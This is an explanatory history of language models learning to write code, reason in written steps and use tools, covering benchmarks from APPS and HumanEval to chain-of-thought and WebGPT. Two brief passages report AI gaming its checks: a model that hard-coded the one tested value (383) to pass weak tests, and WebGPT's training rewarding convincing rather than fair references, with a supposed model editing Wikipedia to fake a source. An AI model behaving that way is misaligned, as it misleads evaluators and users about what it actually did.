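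The software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory covered the paper within months, in a post titled *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012). In *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, Allamanis and Sutton (2013) trained an n-gram model on 352 million lines of Java, a hundred times as much code as in the earlier paper, and got significantly better suggestions. This was an early sign that models of code improve with more data.

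### A network that imitated Linux

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (May 2015), Karpathy tried a neural network instead of counting. He trained LSTMs with about 10 million parameters to predict the next character in 474 megabytes of C code from the Linux operating system's repository, then used them to generate code.

The output looked like a real C program. The network opened and closed brackets correctly, indented its lines, used strings and pointers properly, and added comments. Sometimes it began a new file by reproducing the standard GNU licence character by character. It was much worse at keeping track of variables, using some that it had never defined and defining others that it never used. It also returned values from functions declared to return nothing, and one function checked whether a variable was equal to itself. Karpathy did not think the code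 would compile, and the code had no purpose because nobody had asked the network for a particular program.

The post went viral, as Thomas recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (2025). A forum user who shared it in *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* took it as a hint that strong AI might be near. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg praised the results but thought most readers were impressed for the wrong reasons, because simple character-counting models also generate surprisingly good text. The brackets in the generated code are stronger evidence than its general look, because a model that sees only the last few characters cannot keep track of a bracket opened ten lines earlier.

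Karpathy released his training program, so anyone could repeat the demonstration. But he gave no score for the Linux code, and later researchers had none to compare with their own.

### The rival approach: searching for a program

Researchers in program synthesis, the field of generating programs automatically, had mostly used other methods. In deductive synthesis, the user writes a precise logical specification and the system searches for a program that satisfies it. In inductive synthesis, the user supplies examples of inputs and outputs. For example, someone with a spreadsheet column of full names might type the initials for the first two, and the system would search for a short program that produces both and apply it to the rest.

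There were good reasons to expect progress from this approach. A search procedure can check each candidate program and discard those that fail, which Karpathy's network could not do. Search also does not need a large collection of existing programs. Its weakness is the number of candidates. With 20 possible operations at each step, there are 3.2 million five-step programs and about 10 trillion ten-step programs. Researchers kept the number down by using small, purpose-built languages, and better search seemed likely to extend the method to larger ones. By 2017 some were training neural networks to guide the search. One such system, DeepCoder, used the input-output examples to predict which functions the program was likely to call.

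This work had not reached everyday programming by 2021. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, describe renewed interest in such methods but note that they mostly could not yet handle general-purpose languages like Python. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, add that formal specifications are rigid and that a few examples seldom specify everything a program should do. Some researchers had instead described programs in ordinary language, but for narrow purposes such as short database queries.

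Language models eventually became better than search at turning plain descriptions into Python, but they used its main method of generating many candidate programs and testing each one.

### Completion tools and demonstrations, 2019 and 2020

Deep TabNine appeared in July 2019, five months after GPT-2. Its creator, Jacob Jackson, started from GPT-2 and trained the model on about two million GitHub files. The Next Web's *This AI powered autocompleter tool can speed up your coding* described it as text prediction for programming languages. Deep TabNine could also infer a function's name, parameters and return type from documentation in ordinary language, which brought it closer to code synthesis than earlier completion tools.

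The announcement quickly caught programmers' attention, getting over 4,000 likes on Twitter in 24 hours (Synced, 2019). Slashdot's *New AI-Assisted Coding Tool Called 'Amazing'* passed on a report from The Verge, and readers joked about Skynet writing itself. Karpathy, an AI specialist, said in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub that he had tried something similar in 2015 and found it "wasn't very useful at the time", but thought that with GPT-2 and more focused effort the idea might start to work quite well. His forecast, made two years before Codex, was correct.

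Microsoft was doing similar work. In November 2019, Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) described the company's *Pythia* system, which ranked likely method calls and was already part of its IntelliCode extension. In May 2020, Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020) presented a successor in *IntelliCode Compose* that completed whole lines, using a variant of GPT-2 they had trained from scratch on 1.2 billion lines of code in four programming languages.

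Svyatkovskiy and colleagues mainly measured edit similarity, which reflects how few characters a person would have to change to turn the suggestion into the code the programmer actually wrote. The Python model scored 86.7%, against 59.7% for the best n-gram model, and 93% of its suggestions were grammatically valid. Users inside Microsoft accepted only 10% of the suggestions they saw. The researchers attributed this partly to the momentum of typing, since people rarely stop after each keystroke to read a suggestion. A reader could reasonably have concluded from these figures that code prediction was becoming a convenience, but not that a model could write a correct function from a description.

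Two demonstrations came closer. At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2020, the audience saw a language model write code from descriptions, and in July early users of GPT-3 circulated examples of it producing web pages from descriptions. Neither demonstration showed how often the model failed. Almost a year later, Hendrycks and colleagues still called the evidence that GPT-3 could generate code anecdotal.

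Of these signals, Hindle and colleagues' experiment was the easiest to repeat and improve on, because it used public code and a standard measure. But it measured how predictable code was, and IntelliCode Compose's scores measured how closely its suggestions resembled existing code, so neither showed whether a program worked. A better kind of test existed by 2019, when Sumith Kulal and colleagues ran machine-written C++ programs against test cases, although their system translated line-by-line instructions that already spelled out the solution. Running such tests on programs that GPT-3 wrote from ordinary problem descriptions would have measured the ability shown in the 2020 demonstrations.

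### APPS, May 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues created APPS, a public collection of 10,000 problems from programming websites, with over 130,000 test cases. The problems range from counting the vowels in a word to international competition questions. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

GPT-3 solved 3 of the 5,000 test problems. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.6% of those at job-interview level and none from competitions. The comparison favoured GPT-Neo, because the researchers fine-tuned it on APPS but gave GPT-3 only two solved examples in its prompt. But GPT-Neo was about 65 times smaller, and one likely reason it still did better was that its original training data included code from GitHub. About 59% of GPT-3's answers to introductory problems contained syntax errors, mistakes of grammar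 that stop a program from running, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's.

APPS also showed why earlier measures had been a poor guide. Hendrycks and colleagues compared each model's programs with human solutions using BLEU, a measure of text overlap from machine translation. BLEU rose as the problems got harder, although the models solved fewer of them. A program can share most of its text with a correct solution and still fail, or solve the problem with very different code.

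"Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS", published two months before Codex, concluded that models were beginning to learn to code and offered the APPS benchmark as a way to foresee later progress.

### Codex, July 2021

Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python collected from GitHub in May 2020. They did this, they wrote, because GPT-3 could already write simple programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that Python programmers put at the top of a function, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

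"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) introduced HumanEval, a public set of 164 problems for testing Codex. Each problem gives the first line of a function and its docstring, and the model has to write the rest. The code must pass every test for that problem, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. OpenAI wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones, and Codex might have memorised them.

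A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can attempt the same problem many times and produce different programs. The measure pass@k gives the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The model writes n programs for a problem, of which c pass every test. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. Chen and colleagues used n = 200. If 10 of the 200 programs pass, then pass@1 is 5%. For ten attempts, C(190, 10) / C(200, 10) is 0.59, so pass@10 is 41%.

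The table combines scores from Chen and colleagues and from Hendrycks and colleagues. Tabnine is the largest free model that the makers of Deep TabNine offered in 2021, and GPT-J is another open model trained partly on code.

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | APPS introductory, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 billion | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | – | – | 0.2% |
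| Tabnine | – | 2.6% | 7.6% | – |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% | – |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% | – |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% | 4.1% |

The 12-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and Codex have the same design, so the rise from 0% to 28.8% came from training on code. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3 made training faster but did not improve the final result. After more fine-tuning on self-contained functions, Codex reached 37.7% with one attempt per problem and 77.5% with a hundred attempts per problem.

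The second figure applies only if someone has tests to pick out the correct program, which a programmer using an autocomplete tool usually doesn't. When the researchers instead chose the program with the highest average probability per token according to the model, 44.5% of their choices were correct.

The jump is far less visible on APPS, where single-attempt scores barely changed in the summer when code synthesis became widely known. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems in one attempt, about the same as GPT-Neo, even though only GPT-Neo had been fine-tuned on APPS. With 1,000 attempts, Codex solved 25%. Austin and colleagues suspected that a model that can program may still fail competition-style problems because they hide the necessary algorithm inside a story.

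In the Codex family, loss after training on code fell smoothly with model size, following a power law with an exponent of 0.13. Doubling a model's size multiplied its loss by 0.91, compared with 0.95 under Kaplan's law for general text. HumanEval scores also rose gradually, starting from 2% at 12 million parameters. The 85-million-parameter Codex solved 8% of the problems, though it was smaller than the smallest GPT-2. A group with enough code, a modest model and a set of tests might therefore have measured the ability in 2019. Tabnine's score of 2.6% suggests that the product people called amazing that year could seldom have written a whole function, but that score would still have been a usable starting point for a forecast.

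Chen and colleagues tested Codex on artificial problems that chained simple instructions, such as converting a text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra instruction cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, which roughly matches the formula p^k when p, the accuracy per step, is between a third and a half. Chen and colleagues also judged that a strong student finishing an introductory course would solve more of HumanEval than Codex did.

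HumanEval's tests were also too lenient. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that adding more tests per problem lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, depending on the model. Most of the gap between GPT-3 and Codex would remain after corrections of that size.

### A general model that could program, August 2021

A month after Codex, Austin and colleagues at Google showed that a model did not need special training on code to write short programs. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters and was trained mainly on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Pages containing code, such as question-and-answer sites, made up less than 1% of its training tokens. They tested it on 974 short Python problems they had commissioned for a new public benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP).

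With a few solved examples in the prompt, the model solved 59.6% of the test problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed three tests. Only about 17% of individual attempts passed, and many problems were solved by just one or two of the 80. Fine-tuning on 374 examples raised the share of problems solved by about ten percentage points for most model sizes.

The choice of score also affected how predictable progress looked. From 244 million parameters upwards, the share of problems solved at least once rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The share of individual attempts that succeeded rose less regularly, and this was the measure behind the jump Ganguli and colleagues cited. A forecaster with the smaller models' results could have extrapolated the first measure much more safely than the second.

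Austin and colleagues looked for explanations other than programming skill for the model's successes. Memorisation seemed unlikely to account for much, because only 3.3% of the problems had more than half of their solution's lines anywhere in the training data. Weak tests mattered more, since about 12% of the apparent successes failed when the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 problems. In one case the task was to recognise Woodall numbers, a mathematical sequence, and the only positive example in the tests was 383. The model wrote a program that returned "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else.

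Austin and colleagues also asked the model to predict what a given program would output. Even with the code, a description and worked examples in the prompt, the model was right less than 30% of the time, and fine-tuning did little to help. They considered the ability to predict output a prerequisite for saying that a model understands its programs. The weakness mattered less in practical use, because a computer can run the program and return the result to the model.

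## Reasoning in written steps, 2017 to 2022

When Austin and colleagues asked a model what a program would output, it had to answer without first working through the program line by line. Language models of that time did badly on most problems that take several steps, including school arithmetic, but did much better when the prompt led them to write out the steps before answering. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It became widely known in 2022 through two papers by researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo. Players of a text adventure game had found the same effect in July 2020, in a model that people were already using, and researchers had trained a network on written solutions by 2017.

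### Learning algebra from written solutions, 2017

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, wanted a network to solve multiple-choice algebra problems like those in American graduate admission tests. A network learns little about this from questions paired only with final answers, because many different calculations give the right number and most of those calculations fail on other questions. So the researchers also collected worked solutions, which they called rationales. They started from 34,202 exam-style questions and had crowdworkers write about 70,000 similar ones.

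One question asks for the probability that two cards drawn from a pack are both kings. The solution counts the possible pairs of cards (1,326), counts the pairs of kings (6), and divides to get 1/221. The network wrote a program from a set of 22 operations, such as multiplying or counting combinations, and running the program produced the text of the solution, including the numbers. The system then chose one of the five options.

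Standard networks got about 20% of the 250 test questions right, which is what guessing would give. Ling's system got 36%. It could not learn the task without the written solutions because there were too many possible programs to search.

Ling and colleagues showed that written steps can help a network learn arithmetic. But they had trained their system from scratch on 100,000 solutions to one type of question, and it still got nearly two thirds of the test questions wrong. This result gave little reason to expect a general language model to produce useful steps on request.

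### What players of AI Dungeon found, July 2020

In December 2019, the Utah startup Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a game in which a player types what their character does or says and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful version of its technology in the summer of 2020, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. This was GPT-3, which players knew as the game's "Dragon" model.

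Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) describes how some players tried GPT-3 on arithmetic. The model failed most simple problems such as multiplication, as Brown and colleagues had already reported. But players could get it to solve them by setting up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem one step at a time.

Gwern's ‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory lists the surviving evidence. The oldest entries are anonymous screenshots from the forum 4chan. In one, players talk to Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese novel series, and in another, a character from a visual novel does arithmetic. The next entries are two tweets from 17 July 2020 by a user called KaryoKleptid, who also got GPT-3 to follow procedures such as checking every possibility in turn.

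Zachary Robertson, then a young computer enthusiast, published a more systematic attempt the same month. To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, he first had it describe a method, which was to add the first number to the sum of the rest. He then ran the parts in separate conversations, one returning the first number and another keeping the running total. A full run needed two retries, and GPT-3 made mistakes with larger additions. Robertson presented this as a toy example. One reader who tried similar things in the game got increasingly confused answers.

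In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 had done no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". A researcher at Latitude got it above chance by having it rephrase the sentences before answering. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (Latitude, 2021), published early that year, describes the method. Each example in the prompt had a line headed "reason" between its input and its output, and GPT-3 then wrote its own reason before its output. Larger models seemed to manage more steps. Latitude gave no scores, but Gwern's directory includes a 2020 experiment that reached 69% on the same test, where guessing gets 50%.

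The story reached a wide audience only in April 2026, when The Atlantic published an article by Reisner on how 4chan gamers "accidentally invented AI reasoning". Many retellings give the wrong dates. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* places the discovery in 2022 and Google's paper in January 2024, and AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* also places the discovery in 2022. Both dates are wrong, and the discovery must have come before 2022 because an academic paper from February 2021 cites both Robertson and KaryoKleptid.

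### From forum posts to papers, 2021

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) noted in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that users had mostly shared successful prompting techniques on blogs and social media, and they set out to describe these techniques more formally. Their main experiment tested translation from French. Without examples, a mid-sized GPT-3 model scored 18.7 BLEU in their tests with the prompt format from the GPT-3 paper, and 33.3 with a simpler format that gave just the names of the two languages followed by colons. Even with ten examples, the original format reached only 27.9. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples often point the model to a task it has already learned. The result also meant that published scores could badly understate what GPT-3 could do.

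They also discussed prompts that make a model break a problem into parts before answering, such as one that began "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They explained that GPT-3 has trouble predicting the next word when a writer would have done a lot of silent reasoning before writing it. They credited the players and Robertson, but did not measure how much the technique improved scores.

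Two papers that autumn did measure the effect of written steps, though both relied mainly on further training. In October, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems. Each takes two to eight steps and comes with a solution that a person wrote out in sentences. In a typical problem, a duck eats 3.5 pounds of insects a week, and the solver has to work out how much ten ducks eat in a day by multiplying 3.5 by 10 and then dividing by 7. Each operation is easy, but the solver has to choose the right ones and make no mistakes. In a small sample, children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

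Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on these solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. This controlled comparison of answers with and without steps used a model much smaller than GPT-3 and appeared three months before Google's paper. It followed Ling's approach, but with a larger pre-trained model instead of a network trained from scratch.

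In November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues, several of whom had worked with Austin, returned to the problem of predicting a program's output. In *Show Your Work*, they fine-tuned models to write the intermediate results of a calculation into a "scratchpad". For a program, this meant listing the value of each variable after each line. This worked better than predicting the answer directly for long addition, polynomials and Python programs.

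They also tested polynomials with a few worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, and the share of correct answers rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. A paper had now reported the effect of written steps in the prompt alone, though only for a narrow kind of calculation. Gwern counts scratchpads as one of several rediscoveries of what the players had found, along with one by EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group.

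### Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022

In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method and tested it broadly. They wrote eight arithmetic questions, each with a few sentences of working before the answer, and put these in the prompt ahead of the question to be solved. For comparison, they used a second prompt with the same questions and only the answers. They ran both prompts on five sizes of Google's LaMDA model, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters.

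On four sets of easy problems, the largest models already did fairly well without written steps and gained little from them. They gained more on two harder sets. LaMDA's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 45.0% on MultiArith, a set of problems published in 2015, and from 6.3% to 14.8% on GSM8K. Using a program to correct the arithmetic in the written steps raised its GSM8K accuracy to 19.5%, slightly above the 18% reached by a GPT-3 model that had a calculator and was fine-tuned on 500 solutions.

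The benefit of written steps depended heavily on model size. Scores on the two hard sets hardly rose from the smallest model to the largest with answer-only prompts, but rose steeply with written steps. The steps beat answer-only prompts only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly, so a researcher with access only to an 8-billion-parameter model would have had good evidence that the method was harmful. Cobbe's much smaller model had benefited from written steps, but only after training on thousands of them.

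The method also worked on other kinds of problem. In one, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. The examples in the prompt involved only two people. With written steps, the largest model could also handle three or four people, while with ordinary prompts it failed almost completely on these longer cases.

A later version of the paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), added results for PaLM, a new Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM solved about 18% of GSM8K with the ordinary prompt and about 57% with the eight worked examples. The best earlier result was 55%, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 on thousands of examples and training a second model to check its solutions. Fine-tuned GPT-3 alone had scored 33%.

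The gains on other tasks varied. With written steps, PaLM was 95.4% accurate at classifying sentences about sport as plausible or implausible, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. The steps added very little to its score on a general common-sense test. On Ling's algebra questions, PaLM with written steps came within two points of the best specialised system but did not beat it.

### "Let's think step by step", May 2022

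Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were unnecessary. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, the model wrote out its reasoning. They then used a second prompt containing that reasoning to get the final answer.

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with worked examples still did better, at about 49% on GSM8K, but someone has to write the examples.

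Kojima and colleagues also compared sentences on MultiArith. Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about splitting the problem into steps scored 72.2%, so it would have worked well if anyone had tested it on such a model earlier. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as adding no sentence. The model therefore needed wording that led it to write out steps, and several phrases worked.

The table puts the GSM8K results side by side, in percentages of problems solved.

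| Model | Answer only | With written steps | What led the model to write steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 design, 6 billion parameters | 5.2 | 20.6 | Fine-tuning on written solutions |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.3 | 14.8 | Eight worked examples in the prompt |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 18 | 57 | Eight worked examples in the prompt |
| GPT-3 with further training | 10.4 | 40.7 | The sentence "Let's think step by step" |

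### Why written steps help

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. GPT-3 passes its input through 96 layers, one after another, and then has to produce the next token, whether it is finishing a proverb or a long multiplication. If the answer depends on a longer sequence of operations than the layers can carry out, the model can only guess.

Writing an intermediate result gets around this limit. To multiply 23 by 47, the model can write that 23 times 40 is 920 and that 23 times 7 is 161, then add the two. Once the model has written 920, the number is part of its input and available from the first layer when it computes the next token, so the text serves as working memory. Each step is also easier than the whole problem and more like something the model has often seen, so the model is much more likely to get it right. This matters because a mistake at any step usually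 makes the final answer wrong.

Gwern guesses that a model doesn't write out its working without being asked because people rarely show theirs in ordinary text. A model that imitates such text tends to answer at once, even when it cannot compute the answer in time.

Wei and colleagues tested other explanations by changing the examples in the prompt. The table gives LaMDA's accuracy in percent.

| What the model wrote | MultiArith | GSM8K |
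|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| The answer, then the steps | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| The steps, then the answer | 45.0 | 14.8 |

The dots gave the model more tokens, and so more computation, but they recorded no intermediate results and did not help. Steps written after the answer did not help either, which counts against the idea that the examples merely activated relevant knowledge in the model. An equation helped on problems of one or two steps, but on the harder problem sets the model apparently needed ordinary language to work out which equation to write.

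When LaMDA's answer was right, its written steps were usually sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 of its correct GSM8K solutions and found faulty reasoning in only two. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were nearly right, with one arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding. Wei and colleagues judged only what the model wrote and left open whether the network is really reasoning.

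### Who discovered it

The first version of Wei's paper described the work as "the first to use a prompting-based approach" to draw reasoning out of an unmodified large model. Taken literally, that was wrong, because KaryoKleptid, Robertson and the 4chan players had all done so with prompts in July 2020. Latitude had also published essentially the same format, with a reason between the question and the answer, about a year before the paper, and Nye and colleagues had reported scores for one kind of problem. The main text of the later version omits the sentence. Neither version's main text mentions the players, and both cite Reynolds and McDonell only to say that small changes to a prompt can affect the results.

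The players showed that GPT-3 could sometimes solve problems in written steps. Posters could retry many times and show only their best attempt, but luck is a poor explanation for a correct multiplication in which every partial result is also correct. A blind guess at a four-digit answer has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being right. The only question was whether the model could do this at all, so a few good screenshots were fairly strong evidence.

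Conversations with a character could not show how often reasoning in written steps worked. The person may also have supplied some of the reasoning, by asking again when a step went wrong or choosing a next question that hinted at the answer. Wei and colleagues ruled this out by using the same eight examples for every problem in a set, and Kojima and colleagues by using the same sentence. Researchers also needed a controlled comparison to separate the effect of the steps from that of extra computation, and models of several sizes to find where the method starts to work.

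This evidence does not fully support Reisner's headline, because the reasoning models of 2024 and later also depended on reinforcement learning, in which the players had no part. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of the article, reports that Robertson presented his work in September 2020 without realising its importance and later remembered little of it. The players deserve credit for discovering the effect, and Wei and colleagues for the first broad measurement.

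GPT-3 already had the ability when the players found it. Wei and colleagues wrote the eight examples in their prompts without tuning them, and got results on the original GPT-3 comparable to LaMDA's. MultiArith was five years old in 2020, so anyone with access to GPT-3 could have run much the same experiment that July. They would probably have seen accuracy on MultiArith jump from under 10% to about 45%. The 57% on GSM8K required PaLM, so GPT-3's hidden ability was a good deal smaller than the best-known numbers from 2022 suggest.

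In his notes on *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak cites the long gap after GPT-3's release as a reason to doubt that pre-release tests can reliably measure a model's abilities. About 18 months passed between the players' discovery and Wei's paper, probably for several reasons.

The discovery first appeared where few researchers would look for it, mostly without scores that anyone could compare or improve on. Enthusiasts discussed it widely, though, and Gwern highlighted it on a page about GPT-3. People who followed that community could have known about it in 2020, but those who relied on academic papers had to wait at least until Reynolds and McDonell published.

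Few researchers could have properly tested prompts that included written reasoning steps. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 until November 2021, and other developers announced models of that size only about a year after GPT-3. Most academics worked with models so small that including these steps would have lowered the models' scores.

Researchers also tended to treat a low score as a measure of what the model could do. Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 on arithmetic with questions and bare answers, and it was natural to conclude from its failures that it needed more size or more training. Gwern's *GPT 3* page argued at the time that a bad answer may only mean the prompt was bad, whereas a good one proves that the model has some piece of knowledge, so what matters is whether any prompt works. This rule is hard to apply because nobody can try every prompt, but any mathematics teacher might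 have suggested the one that worked here.

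## Using tools, 2015 to 2023

Writing out steps lets a language model store intermediate results, but the model still has to compute each result itself, and it has no information about events after its training. Tool use addresses both problems by letting the model call an outside program, such as a calculator or a search engine, and use the output. This became widely known in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services and a program called Auto-GPT used GPT-4 to pursue open-ended goals. Researchers had combined all the parts of the method by January 2022.

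### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so another program has to carry out the call. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, give an example with a calculator:

1. The model writes "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or", then an opening bracket, the call `Calculator(400 / 1400)` and an arrow.
2. The arrow is the agreed sign that a result comes next. A program watching the output pauses the model there and sends the sum to a calculator.
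3. The program adds the calculator's result, 0.29, and a closing bracket to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text and writes "29%) passed the test."

The result of a tool call becomes part of the model's input, just as a written intermediate step does, but the model did not have to compute it. Any tool works if its input and output can be written as text. The surrounding program controls which calls run, and if it lets the model make a new call after each result, the model can work through a task with many steps. People call such a system an agent.

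Using tools requires deciding when to call one, which one to call and what to send it. In the early systems, researchers made most of these decisions by hand.

### Networks that chose the operation, 2015 to 2019

Neural networks of 2015 could not reliably add two binary numbers. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) therefore gave a network nine ready-made operations, such as sum, count and "greater than", and trained it to choose among them. The network answered questions about tables of numbers in four steps, picking an operation and usually a column at each step. To add up the numbers in column H for rows where C is above 50.32 and E is below 20.21, it selected "greater" on C, "lesser" on E, "and", then "sum" on H.

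Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to produce small changes in the output, but a choice between two operations is all or nothing. During training, the network therefore ran every operation on every column and blended the results according to the probability it gave each one. In testing, it used only the most probable choice. It learned from 50,000 questions with their tables and final answers, without being shown the right sequence of operations.

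The network answered 99% of questions about ten-column tables correctly, although over a third of the question patterns were not in its training data. On an easier version of the task, an LSTM without the operations reached about 80%, and fell to 30% when the test used larger numbers. But all the questions came from a simple grammar, and when Neelakantan and colleagues varied the wording on five-column tables, accuracy dropped to 89%. The operations were also built into the network, so an ordinary calculator or search engine could not have replaced them.

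*Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019) used real text and put the calculator outside the network. The system was built on BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole passage at once instead of continuing it. One question asked how many more Chinese than European nationals lived in Bangkok. The system selected subtraction and took 55,893 and 48,341 from the passage, and the calculator computed the answer, 7,552. The previous best system had answered −55,893.

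On DROP, a set of such questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 44% to 77%. Some of this gain probably came from BERT itself, since the earlier system could also add and subtract but used an older network. The designers still had to anticipate which operations people would need. Adding one operation, subtraction from 100, raised the score on the development questions from 66.5% to 75.5%, because many questions asked what percentage of a population did not belong to some group. The model could learn to use multiplication and division from a few hundred word problems, but only after Andor and colleagues added them to the list of operations.

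The web offers a much wider range of actions. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform where agents used a mouse and keyboard to do tasks on websites. Crowdworkers wrote questions and showed how to answer them on real sites. The researchers saved the web traffic so that agents could practise on an offline copy. Agents trained by imitation and by trial and error completed a range of the tasks.

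Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explained why progress was slow in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. One mistake can ruin the sequence of actions needed to book a flight or reply to an email, so an agent that learns by trial and error may never have a success to learn from. *World of Bits* anticipated today's web agents by several years, but it gave little reason to think that they would be built from models trained to predict text.

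### Language models with calculators, search and browsers, 2021 and 2022

In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021), Komeili, Shuster and Weston added web search to Facebook's chatbots so that they could discuss recent events and invent fewer facts. The researchers collected 9,633 conversations in which one person could search the web and did so in about 85% of their turns. They then trained one network to turn a conversation into a search query and another to write a reply from the pages found. The system beat chatbots without search in both automatic and human evaluations. However, search was its only tool and a fixed step in its design, so the model did not have to decide when to use it.

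Three months later, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) let a language model use a calculator through the text it wrote. They used a program and a fine-tuned model to mark the calculations in GSM8K's written solutions with double angle brackets. A model fine-tuned on these solutions learned to write the marks as ordinary text. During testing, whenever it wrote a marked expression and an equals sign, a short Python program calculated the value and inserted it in place of the model's own next tokens.

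This is almost exactly the loop described above, although it was only a technical detail in a paper about something else. In the paper's comparison of answers with and without written steps, only the model that wrote steps could use the calculator, which may explain part of its lead.

A calculator cannot correct a badly planned solution. In one problem, three German Shepherds each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs each eat 3, so together they eat 147 kilograms in a week. The largest fine-tuned model multiplied 5 and 3 by seven days and added the results to get 56. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had counted only one dog of each breed.

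In December 2021, OpenAI went from single tool calls to long sequences of them. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text of the current page, and replied with a command to search, follow a link, scroll, find text or save a quotation. It could take up to 100 actions before writing an answer with references.

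The researchers trained the model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a second model to score answers. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, evaluators preferred its answers to those written by the demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

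This was strong evidence that a language model could use a tool over many steps, but only to answer questions, and with a lot of human training data. The preferences were also a weaker guide to accuracy than they may seem. On a test built around popular misconceptions, the system gave true answers 75% of the time and sometimes quoted very unreliable sites. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewarded references that evaluators would find convincing, even if those references did not reflect the evidence fairly.

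They also considered that a model with more access, such as the ability to fill in forms, might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training could reinforce this. They thought their own system posed very little risk because it could only send search queries and follow existing links. They argued that developers of more capable models should have to provide stronger evidence of safety before giving those models web access, even during training.

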